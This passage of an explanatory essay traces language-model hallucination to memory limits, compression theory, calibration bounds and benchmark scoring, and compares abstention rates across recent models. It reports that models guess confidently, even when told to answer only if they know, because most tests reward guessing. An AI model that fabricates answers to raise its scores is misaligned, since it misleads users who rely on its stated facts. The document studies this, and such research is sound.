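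Short training is a plausible alternative explanation. Qwen3-8B was trained on each fact only about 20 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per parameter. A larger adapter may do better because it learns faster rather than because it holds more. Training the small adapters for much longer would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a proxy and warn against equating it with B.

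Training on the largest fact sets also caused more errors than limited memory requires. At rank 16, Qwen3-8B's error rates correspond to about 5,060 right answers after training on 8,192 facts, but only about 3,960 after training on 28,672, of which guessing alone would have produced about 2,870. An ideal learner would have learned 8,192 of the larger set's facts as well as before and guessed the rest, for an error rate of 75 per cent instead of 86. New facts must have interfered with old ones, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that overloaded models fall below their capacity.

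For a whole language model, nobody knows what value of B to use. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that the memory available for random facts may be far smaller than the number of parameters suggests. Common training methods discourage pure memorisation, and language and reasoning take priority because they reduce the loss more. We can therefore use the bound to predict how errors should change as a model sees more facts or gets more memory, but not yet to calculate the error rate of a particular chatbot.

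### Wrong answers or blanks

Random answers are a worst case. Real answers often follow patterns, so a model can guess a fact it has never seen with better than one-in-K accuracy. For example, a person's name may help predict their country of birth. The bound applies in full only to the part of a fact that can't be predicted from other information.

Wang and colleagues also leave out the memory needed to record which questions the answers belong to, since the 160 bits cover only the answers. Listing which 50 of the 5,000 questions the learner has seen would take about 400 bits, more than its whole memory. A learner that must always answer may not need the list, because any digit is as good a guess as another for an unseen question. But a learner that is allowed to say "I don't know" has to tell the questions it has stored from the ones it hasn't, which also takes memory.

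The bound assumes that the learner must answer every question. If it could decline, and the addresses still did not count against its memory, it could store 48 answers exactly, reply only to those questions and make no errors, but it would decline the other 4,952. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered.

For the 500 facts that the learner has seen, it can use its 160 bits to give 48 right answers and 452 blanks, or to give about 173 right answers and 327 wrong ones. The second strategy scores higher on a test that counts only right answers, but the first is better for a user who would rather have no answer than a false one.

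Both strategies fit in the same memory, so a shortage of bits limits how many questions a model can answer correctly but does not determine what it does with the rest. Guo and Li make a similar objection to earlier compression theories. They argue that simple forgetting would be a natural result of limited capacity, and that the theories do not explain why models so often state falsehoods with high confidence instead.

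## Why lost detail returns as a confident falsehood

A model with too little memory must get some facts wrong, but it could do so in ways readers would notice, such as leaving a gap or giving a vague answer like "in the 1940s". Two results help explain why it can produce a precise falsehood instead. One, from image compression, concerns decoders whose output has to look real. The other, by Guo and Li, concerns memories that have to distinguish true statements from false ones.

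### Two ways to decode the same bits

Suppose a compressed file records only that a woman was born in the 1940s, with all ten years equally likely, and the decoder must print a number for her birth year. If engineers judge the decoder by squared error, the square of the distance from the true year, its best output is the average of the ten years, 1944.5, which gives an average squared error of 8.25. Any reader can see that the file has lost detail, because 1944.5 is not a year.

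A second decoder has to print a record that could pass for real, so it picks one of the ten years at random. The result looks flawless, but the average squared error doubles to 16.5.

Blur in a compressed photograph comes from averaging, as the year 1944.5 did. The file doesn't record the position of every blade of grass, so many pictures fit it, and their average is smooth. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) traces the blur of low-quality JPEGs to reverse water-filling, which drops a photograph's fine detail because that detail is the weakest part of the signal.

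Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added realism to rate-distortion theory. They don't judge it picture by picture. Instead, they compare the distribution of the decoder's outputs with the distribution of the originals. Realism is perfect if every kind of picture comes out exactly as often as it occurs among real pictures. Their rate-distortion-perception function is

R(D, P) = the smallest I(X; X̂) for which the average distortion is at most D and d(p, p̂) is at most P

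Here X is the original, X̂ is the decoder's output, and I(X; X̂) is the number of bits the output contains about the original. The function d measures how far the distribution of outputs, p̂, is from the distribution of originals, p. Setting P = 0 requires perfect realism, and removing the limit P gives the ordinary rate-distortion function.

Blau and Michaeli proved that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect realism increases the number of bits needed to reach the same distortion, for at least some levels of distortion. A more sophisticated measure of distortion can reduce this increase but generally doesn't eliminate it.

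A decoder needs no information about the original picture to produce a realistic one, if the result doesn't have to be accurate. Hamdi and Gündüz point out that it could ignore the file and pick a picture at random from a fixed database, which would give perfectly realistic output at a rate of zero bits.

### The price of looking real

Blau and Michaeli showed that, for squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the lowest possible distortion. *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proved that the distortion exactly doubles. The best realistic decoder picks at random among the originals that fit the stored bits, giving each its correct probability. The true original and the output are then like two independent draws from the same group. Both have the same expected squared distance from the group's average, and the expected squared error between them is the sum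 of those two distances.

Yan and colleagues also proved that an encoder designed for the lowest squared error is still the best when the output has to look real. The same stored bits can therefore come out blurred or sharp, depending only on the decoder. In the birth-year example, the file contained "1940s" in both cases.

Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, explain that the doubling applies when a whole sequence of outputs must have the same statistics as a sequence of originals, and when the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. If each output only has to look real by itself, the added error can be much smaller. For values that follow a bell curve, one bit per value allows a squared error as low as 25 per cent of the variance. By Chen and Khisti's formula, requiring each value to look real by itself raises this to 26.8 per cent, while requiring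 whole sequences to look real raises it to 50 per cent.

### Sharp pictures of the wrong thing

Blau and Michaeli illustrated the trade-off by training 98 pairs of encoders and decoders on small pictures of handwritten digits. At 2 bits per picture, an encoder can send only four different messages. Decoders trained only for low error produced four poor-quality shapes. Decoders trained for realism as well produced clean, varied digits, but most of these were not the digit in the original picture, and these decoders were less accurate on average.

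The same thing happens in full-size photographs. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, compressed a photograph from 4.1 megabytes to 159 kilobytes with HiFiC, a method whose decoder is a neural network trained to produce realistic pictures. The number 2264-7668 in the photograph became 2254-7664, in digits that were still easy to read. Google's text recognition software also read the false number. In a JPEG of the same photograph at almost the same file size, the number was hard to read, so viewers could see that it was unreliable.

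Like the Xerox copier, HiFiC turned one clear number into another. The copier did so because of a bug, but HiFiC was working as intended, since its designers had trained the decoder to fill in missing detail convincingly.

Hofer and Böhme call such changes of meaning "miscompressions". They tested five neural compression methods, examined 552 pictures by eye, and found miscompressions with all five methods. In one case, green arrows on a traffic light became plain green circles, which mean something different to drivers. In others, a car's brake lights went out and a cross vanished from a church tower. Not every picture had such errors, and one method tended to destroy text visibly instead of changing it. The study didn't measure how often miscompressions occur.

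Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) reviews methods based on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. It reports that reconstructions can look perfectly realistic and still differ substantially from the original, and that at extremely low bit rates the decoder invents entire large structures. According to *Preserve to Compress* (2026), as realism becomes easier to achieve, the field's main difficulty is becoming making sure that the detail belongs to the original picture.

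### What blur looks like in words

In text, the equivalent of a blurred picture is an answer that is less specific but still true, such as "in the 1940s" instead of a year. But language models often give more detail than they reliably know. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people. Ministral 3, a model with 3 billion parameters, got 38.4 per cent of the dates right. When the researchers cut its answers down to the year, 74.5 per cent were right.

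So for many of these people the model had the right year and added a wrong day or month. (Some of the improvement may have another cause. Where the reference gave only a year, the researchers counted a full date as wrong.)

Prompting the models to answer less specifically when details were uncertain made almost no difference, with 39.3 per cent of answers right. Training helped more. Ellinger and Groh asked each model the same question 20 times and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the replies gave different days in 1879, for example, the target answer was "1879". They then trained the model to give that answer directly.

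The researchers scored answers in a way that rewards detail but punishes errors. A correct full date earns 1 point, a correct year 0.54 and a correct decade 0.36. Declining to answer earns nothing, and any wrong answer loses 1 point. After training, Ministral's average score on dates rose from −0.24 to 0.30. Cutting every answer down to the year would have given only 0.15, so the model had learned to some extent when to be specific. The largest of the four models, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.16 after training, less than the 0.30 it scored when the researchers cut its original answers down to the year.

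The scoring rule can change which answer is better, even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model knows only that a woman was born in the 1940s. On this scale, "in the 1940s" scores 0.36, while a random year from that decade scores −0.85 on average. On a test that accepts only the exact year, the vague answer scores zero, while a random year from the decade is right one time in ten.

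*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a similar trade-off on two sets of factual questions. Rewriting uncertain claims in more general terms made them more likely to be true but less informative.

### How much of this carries over to language models

Pretraining pushes a language model towards being a decoder whose output looks realistic. As the loss falls, text sampled from the model becomes more like text that people wrote. Biographies usually give an exact year of birth, so a model that imitates them will usually give one too, whether or not it has stored the right one. It will write "in the 1940s" about as often as biographers do in similar sentences, even though they may have had the exact date and the model may not.

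This resemblance is close, but the theorems on image compression don't automatically apply to chatbots. Blau and Michaeli, like Yan and colleagues, study an encoder that receives one item at a time and a decoder that has to restore it. A chatbot answers each question from the same weights it uses for everything else. Post-training also changes the chatbot's output, so that output no longer has to match the distribution of ordinary text.

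The doubling holds for squared error, but people usually count a birthday as right or wrong. In the earlier example of the woman born in 1947, always choosing the most likely year was wrong for 75 per cent of such people. Sampling, which reproduces the full variety of years, was wrong 91 per cent of the time, so the more realistic method still made more errors, but not twice as many.

When facts are completely random and only an exact match counts, a decoder that has to answer loses no accuracy by giving a realistic answer. Blau and Michaeli's proof that realism reduces accuracy requires some possible outputs to be closer to the originals, on average, than others. This condition holds for years under squared error, since 1944 is closer on average to the other years of its decade than 1940 is. But if ten digits are equally likely and only an exact match counts, every digit is an equally good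 guess. The best code then spreads its errors evenly across the digits, so its outputs already have the same distribution as the facts.

An answer also passes as realistic more easily when it is judged alone. Hamdi and Gündüz discuss "batched critics", which judge several outputs together. A chatbot that always guessed 1944 would fail this kind of test because a reader would notice the repetition across 50 answers, but a user who asks about one person sees only one plausible year.

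In *The Lossy Horizon*, Aghanya, Li and Wang (2025) apply lossy compression directly to text. Their compressor hides some of the words and lets a language model predict them. It stores a correction only where the model's first choice is wrong, and it can save space by accepting a less faithful copy. An uncorrected wrong prediction leaves an ordinary word in the text, whereas a damaged photograph might show a smudge. They measure file size against fidelity but do not test the trade-off with realism.

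The image results therefore show that the same incomplete record can produce either a visible blur or convincing invented detail. Applying them to language models is an analogy, though the way pretraining works supports it. The analogy also assumes that the decoder can identify what is missing. The file in the birth-year example contained "1940s", so a decoder could give the decade without inventing a year. A model that has stored millions of facts imperfectly needs some way to distinguish the facts it has retained from those it has lost, and that also takes memory.

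### Memories that accept too much

Guo and Li study this second problem. They imagine a very large set of plausible statements, such as every possible pairing of a person with a birthday. A small, random subset are facts the model has learned. The model scores each statement it receives from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be one of these facts. All other statements count as false, so there are no unseen truths to guess at and the model only has to recognise what it was taught.

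Computer scientists call this task membership testing. One compact tool for it is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a word, a program uses several fixed formulas, called hash functions, to turn the word into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a word later, it calculates the positions again. If any of the bits there is 0, the word is certainly not in the set. If all of them are 1, the program accepts the word, although other words may have set those bits.

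A Bloom filter saves space by not storing the words themselves. It never rejects a word that is in the set, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't. The user can't tell from the answer that this has happened, because the filter returns the same "yes" as it does for a word in the set.

A counting argument shows how much memory such a test needs. Picture a long list of random collections of statements, each of which contains a share q of all plausible statements. The memory stores only the position on this list of a collection that happens to contain all n facts. A random collection contains all of them with probability q^n, so the list needs about 1/q^n entries, and a position on it takes n × log2(1/q) bits. The memory accepts everything in the chosen collection, which means all the facts and also a share q of the non-facts. With b bits per fact,

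share of non-facts accepted = 2^−b

Each extra bit per fact halves the share of falsehoods accepted as true. Carter and others proved in 1978 that no method that must accept every fact can do better.

Guo and Li generalise this to any pattern of scores. When facts are rare among plausible statements, the least memory needed is

bits per fact = sum over all scores of (share of facts with that score) × log2(share of facts with that score / share of non-facts with that score)

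This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of non-facts. It is zero if both groups receive the same scores and grows as their scores become more different. A Bloom filter answers "yes" to all facts and a share q of the non-facts, so the formula gives log2(1/q), as before.

The first half of the proof, like the proof of the coverage-compression bound, starts from the limit that the weights place on the information in the model's replies. Guo and Li then calculate how much information a given separation of scores requires. The information required per fact approaches the divergence as facts become rarer. The second half shows that some memory achieves the limit.

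### The best use of ten bits

Guo and Li studied which scores a model with limited memory should give. They judge the scores by log loss, which is −ln(score) for a fact and −ln(1 − score) for a non-fact. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, applied to a judgement of true or false. They proved that exactly one solution is best. It gives every fact the same score. Most non-facts get a score of 0, and the remaining fraction of non-facts, 2^−b, get the same score as the facts.

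The random collections explain why there are no intermediate scores. The memory can safely give 0 to every statement outside the chosen collection, because all the facts are inside it. The memory has nothing to distinguish facts from non-facts within the collection, so it has to give every statement there the same score.

Suppose a model stores 10 bits per fact, and each fact has a million false alternatives. About 1 in 1,024 of those alternatives would pass as true, or about 977 falsehoods per fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, each birth date came from 67,200 possible dates, so about 66 false dates per person would pass along with the true one.

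The result changes if the memory can forget some facts and so reject them. Guo and Li also analyse this case for simple yes-or-no decisions. The table applies their formula to a memory that keeps every fact and to one that rejects half of them, again with a million false alternatives per fact.

| Memory per fact | Falsehoods accepted per fact, all facts kept | Falsehoods accepted per fact, half the facts rejected |
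|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 31,250 | 244 |
| 10 bits | 977 | 0.24 |
| 15 bits | 31 | 0.0002 |
| 20 bits | 0.95 | less than 0.000001 |

With 10 bits per fact, dropping half the facts removes nearly all the falsehoods. The memory can then use about twice as many bits for each fact it keeps, and each extra bit halves the number of falsehoods it accepts. About two in three of the statements it accepts are then true, compared with one in 978 when it keeps every fact. A model with limited memory can therefore avoid most of these falsehoods, but only by rejecting some facts.

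Log loss pushes that choice towards accepting falsehoods, because its penalty grows without limit as the score of a true statement approaches zero. Suppose the combined loss gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on non-facts. With 10 bits per fact, the memory that keeps every fact can reach a combined loss of about 0.008. The memory that forgets half of them has a combined loss of at least about 0.95, because it can't tell the forgotten facts from falsehoods.

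The weighting also determines how confident the model is in its errors. Guo and Li's theorem fixes the share of non-facts that receive the same score as the facts, but the score itself depends on how heavily the loss weights facts. When the fact and its alternatives have equal total weight, as above, the best common score is 99.9 per cent, so the model is almost certain of the falsehoods it accepts. If every statement had equal weight instead, the million alternatives would together count a million times as much as the single fact, and the best common score would be about 0.1 per cent. The model still couldn't distinguish those falsehoods from the facts, but it would be confident of neither. The theorem therefore explains confident falsehoods only for a model whose training also makes it confident about facts.

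No finite memory can remove every falsehood from an unlimited set of alternatives, unless it rejects all the facts too.

### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested these predictions on small transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. At each training step, a model received all of these strings, labelled as facts, and an equal number of new random strings, labelled as non-facts. The researchers varied how heavily the loss counted errors on facts.

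The models gave most non-facts low scores, but some non-facts scored as high as the facts, as the theorem predicts. This overlap was clearest when the facts' scores were close together. When errors on facts counted for little, both groups' scores spread out, which the theorem does not predict. The models held about 12 per cent more information than an ideal memory would need for the same losses.

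These memories were very small. In one run, the ideal memory with the same losses as the model would have held 1.6 bits per fact. At that size, a memory gives about a third of all non-facts the same score as a fact.

The theorem assumes that facts are rare, so Guo and Li also varied how rare they were. When facts made up 0.3 or 3 per cent of the possible strings, the models needed 12 to 20 per cent more than the minimum. At 30 per cent, they needed 40 to 45 per cent more.

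A second set of tests used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li left its weights unchanged and trained small adapters on 10,000 facts, which were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. The false ISBNs began with the same digits as real ones and had a valid check digit, so the model couldn't reject them for having the wrong form. In all twelve runs, the adapters held 14 to 22 per cent more information than the minimum. Pretraining made the adapters learn faster but did not measurably improve the final balance between memory and errors, even for real ISBNs.

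In one of the ISBN runs, the adapter stored 3.44 bits per fact. Even an ideal memory of that size would give about 9 per cent of false ISBNs the same score as a real one.

These results support the predicted trade-off, but they don't show that the adapters were full. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, while the small transformers stored about 2. Guo and Li attribute the difference to the limited changes that an adapter can make to a model. Training may have limited storage before the number of parameters did, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments with adapters. The minimum is based on the losses each model reached, so a model close to it used its stored information efficiently but may still have had room for more.

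### From judging statements to writing them

Guo and Li's models learned from examples labelled as false, but pretraining provides very few such labels. When a biography in the training data gives 1947 as a year of birth, the model learns to make 1947 more probable there. It is not also shown the wrong years, each marked as wrong. The theorem describes the best a memory could do with perfect labels, so it does not describe what ordinary pretraining produces.

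Judging a statement is also different from generating one. If 977 false statements have the same score as a fact, a model that checks statements can't distinguish them from the fact. But a model that answers a question writes only one date, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that this date will be false. The theorem does apply if a developer scores statements by the probability of generating them and accepts only those above a threshold, because this is also a way of judging statements.

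Like the coverage-compression bound, the argument applies only to random facts. A model that has stored the date of a composer's first concert can reject any later birth date, even if it has not stored the birth date itself.

Within these limits, the theorem shows that making a model answer only when its score is high cannot remove all fabrications and still keep the facts. In the best solution under log loss, the false statements that pass have exactly the same score as the facts, so any threshold that rejects them also rejects every fact. Real models only approximate this solution, so a higher threshold can reduce their errors, but it also rejects more facts, and no threshold can do better than the limit set by the memory. The same limit applies to a score calculated from a model's internal activity, because that activity depends on the same weights.

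More memory for facts moves the limit. Guo and Li suggest further training on the facts in question, which would encourage a model to use more of its capacity for them. They also recommend emphasizing the rejection of non-facts more during training.

Outside memory avoids the limit. A model that can search a database of birthdays doesn't have to store the dates in its weights, and it can check a date against the record. Guo and Li use this to explain why looking up documents reduces fabrication, though they did not test the explanation. It fits Mallen and others' results for less popular facts.

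## Guesses about facts the model never learned

A model with unlimited memory could store every fact in its training text, but it still wouldn't know a birthday that the text never gave. Wang and colleagues' bound shows that a learner in this position will often be wrong if it has to answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves the stronger result that a model whose probabilities match real text must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if nobody asks it a question, its training text contains no errors and its memory has no limit. This is the main rival to the compression account, because it explains fabrication even in a model that has lost no detail from its training text.

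### Good predictors make things up

Kalai and Vempala use a sentence like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday" to show how predicting text differs from writing it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes new sentences of this kind, with a plausible name, dish, restaurant and day, will almost always write something false. Pretraining trains a model to predict text, and a chatbot then uses that skill to write.

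Their theorem depends on calibration, which means that a predictor's probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates about once in a million documents also appear, on average, about once in a million real documents. Calibration on single words would be too weak a requirement. Older trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, met it and still produced mostly gibberish.

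We also need to estimate how much real text concerns facts that the training text never gave. Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of observations that occur exactly once. If we remove one mention of a fact from the training text, the rest still contains that fact unless it was mentioned only once. If 200 out of 1,000 mentions are of such facts, a mention picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of stating a fact that is absent from the other 999. The next mention that anyone writes therefore has about the same chance of stating a fact that is absent from the training text.

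A model that only repeated facts from this training text would never state a falsehood, but it would be miscalibrated, because those facts make up only 80 per cent of real writing. To be calibrated, it would have to devote 20 per cent of its output to statements it hadn't seen. It couldn't tell which of those were true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the new statements it generated would be false.

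Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets, is

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, 20 per cent of facts seen once and a billion possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must fabricate at least 19.3 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that no rule could supply the facts. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

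This version of the bound gives no information for birthdays. Each person has only 364 possible wrong dates, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points.

### From judging statements to generating them

In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues published a more general theory that covers birthdays, questions from users and the answer "I don't know". As OpenAI's paper explains, it starts with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones, as common in the test as in real text, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can act as the judge if we accept every statement whose probability is above a threshold, 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and reject the rest. The researchers proved that

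error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to false statements in the model's writing. It accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above the threshold, which means the model will sometimes generate it. It rejects a valid statement when the model gives too little probability to something that people do write. In a calibrated model, statements below the threshold make up the same share of the output as they do of real text. Valid statements can account for only a little of that share, since each has such a low probability, so the rest must be errors.

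If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about all the errors but wrong about all the valid statements, which gives an error rate of 50 per cent. If 20 per cent of questions concern such people, the judge's overall error rate is at least 10 per cent, and the model's error rate in writing is at least about 20 per cent.

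In practice, nobody knows in advance how many birthdays are missing from the text, so the theory uses the singleton rate to estimate it. This is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For random facts, again with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose 100 million examples concern birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, so a calibrated model must give a false birthday at least 18 per cent of the time. The researchers also proved that a suitable learner can keep the rate to about 20.1 per cent, so the estimate is close. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7 per cent, because the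 third term is much larger.

### Why a silent model predicts badly

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, however many facts it has missed. The bound allows this because the model is badly miscalibrated, as it never produces the birthdays that appear in real documents.

A model that avoids errors by answering "I don't know" would have a higher loss than one that guesses. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all dates needs 8.5 bits to encode a birthday it has never seen. If a second model gives "I don't know" a probability of 99.9 per cent and divides the rest evenly among the dates, it needs 18.5 bits for the same birthday. Pretraining would therefore push the second model towards guessing. A model that only repeats its training documents also avoids errors, but it gives new documents a probability of zero, so no finite code could represent them.

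OpenAI's researchers give a mathematical reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. If δ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by the same number, close to 1, and then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1. Training should find this adjustment if the model is flexible enough to make it. The argument concerns a single threshold and doesn't show that the model is calibrated at every level of probability.

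### One birthday under two accounts

The statistical and compression accounts agree about some birthdays and disagree about others. The table compares a model with unlimited memory to one whose memory is too small to hold its training text.

| Mentions of the birthday in training | Unlimited memory | Too little memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Guess | Guess |
| One | Correct date | Usually a guess, because the date is lost |
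| 1,000 | Correct date | Usually the correct date |

If the training text never gave a person's birthday, a model's wrong guess at it can't come from information lost in compression. Yu and colleagues' formula can't account for this error, because under that formula fabrication disappears if compression destroys no information.

The statistical and compression accounts are easiest to confuse when it comes to facts mentioned only once, such as a person's birthday, because both predict more fabrication when a text contains many of them. In the statistical account, the number of these facts indicates how many other facts the text left out, and the model need not be wrong about the ones it saw. The compression account instead predicts that the facts seen once are themselves among the likeliest to be lost. A correlation between the singleton rate and fabrication therefore doesn't show which account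 is right.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found such a correlation in controlled simulations. The fabrication rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. The researchers then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, which made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the fabrication rate. This is consistent with the theory, in which the lower limit on fabrication falls as miscalibration grows. In a large language model, though, extra weight would also help the model memorise the chosen examples, so a similar result there could support either account.

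A better test would be to count how often each fact appears in the training text, then compare the model's errors on facts that never appear with its errors on facts that appear once. An experimenter could also train models of different sizes on the same text. Larger models should make fewer errors on birthdays that were in the text, but not on those that weren't. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random digits. Training on more facts raised the error on facts the model had seen, but not on names it had never seen, so both kinds of error can occur in the same model. Pan and colleagues' small model gave false answers even about facts mentioned hundreds of times, and Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't require errors on such facts.

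Kalai and Vempala accept this limit. They write that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause fabrication about facts that appear more than once. Their example is the titles of research articles, which usually appear in several places, such as publication indexes and their authors' web pages. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The compression account may therefore explain invented references better than the statistical one does.

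The 2025 theory includes a separate term for models that can't represent what they need to. A trigram model can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "She" or "He" is too far back. When both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen. A model whose weights have too little room for its facts has a similar problem. The theory can cover errors caused by compression, but it doesn't calculate how many errors a given capacity causes. Guo and Li's theorem gives such a figure for the case where every true statement was in the training data.

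### Tests that reward a guess

These bounds apply to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. Post-training could therefore teach a model to decline to answer when it hasn't learned a fact. Yet DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong dates when OpenAI's researchers asked it for Kalai's birthday, even though they told it to answer only if it knew.

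According to OpenAI, models guess because developers want them to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for it, but its scale may rank "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains fabrications.

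They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For an answer with probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a required confidence of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (The paper gives the middle penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.)

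Suppose two models know the answers to the same 600 questions out of 1,000. One declines to answer the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right.

| Result | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 640 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 360 |
| Score with no penalty | 600 | 640 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 600 | 280 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 600 | −2,600 |

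Without a penalty, the guessing model ranks higher even though it has no more knowledge and gave 360 false answers. A special test for fabrication would detect the guessing, but the researchers doubt that a few such tests can outweigh the many that reward it, so they want the main tests to change. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

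This part of the paper is an argument about incentives. It doesn't include an experiment testing whether models fabricate less when a developer changes the scoring.

### Knowledge and abstention in recent models

Some newer tests penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, has a net score equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that got 60 out of 100 questions right, got 10 wrong and declined 30 would have a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 25 per cent.

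Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version launched in October 2026. It answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must answer about 12 per cent incorrectly. On the original version, the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 per cent correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24 per cent incorrectly.

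The next table compares these results with those for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. The results come from ECLeKTic, a deliberately hard set of questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when its makers collected them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), Anthropic extended the set to 12 languages.

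| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or incomplete | Wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, ECLeKTic | 33% | 12% | 55% | 18% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded figures. The questions also differ between rows. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the original AA-Omniscience, and most models score lower on the new version. Mythos Preview recalled far more on easier material, getting 70.2 per cent right on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions.

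Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly than any other model on the list, yet when it lacks the right answer, it still gives a false one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4 per cent. Greater knowledge does not raise the hallucination rate in any simple way, but a model can have a low rate with very little knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8 per cent, and MiniCPM5-1B, with about 1 billion, had the lowest rate of all on the original test, at 1 per cent.

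A low rate on this measure doesn't make a small model a good source of facts, since a program that declined every question would score 0 per cent. But the result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the compression account. A model with about a billion parameters has room for far fewer facts than a leading commercial model, so it should have lost more detail and fabricated more. Instead, it mostly declines to answer when it doesn't know. The smaller Gemma models nearly always guessed in Li's test of obscure facts, so small models can evidently be trained either to guess or to decline.

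Knowledge and caution also vary separately within one company's models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, noted that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is lower by less than the margin of error. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, about half the additional answers must have been right. A test that counted only right answers would have shown this change as an improvement.

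These scores show that what a model does when it lacks an answer depends heavily on its post-training. They don't show whether the training text never contained the answer or the model lost it.

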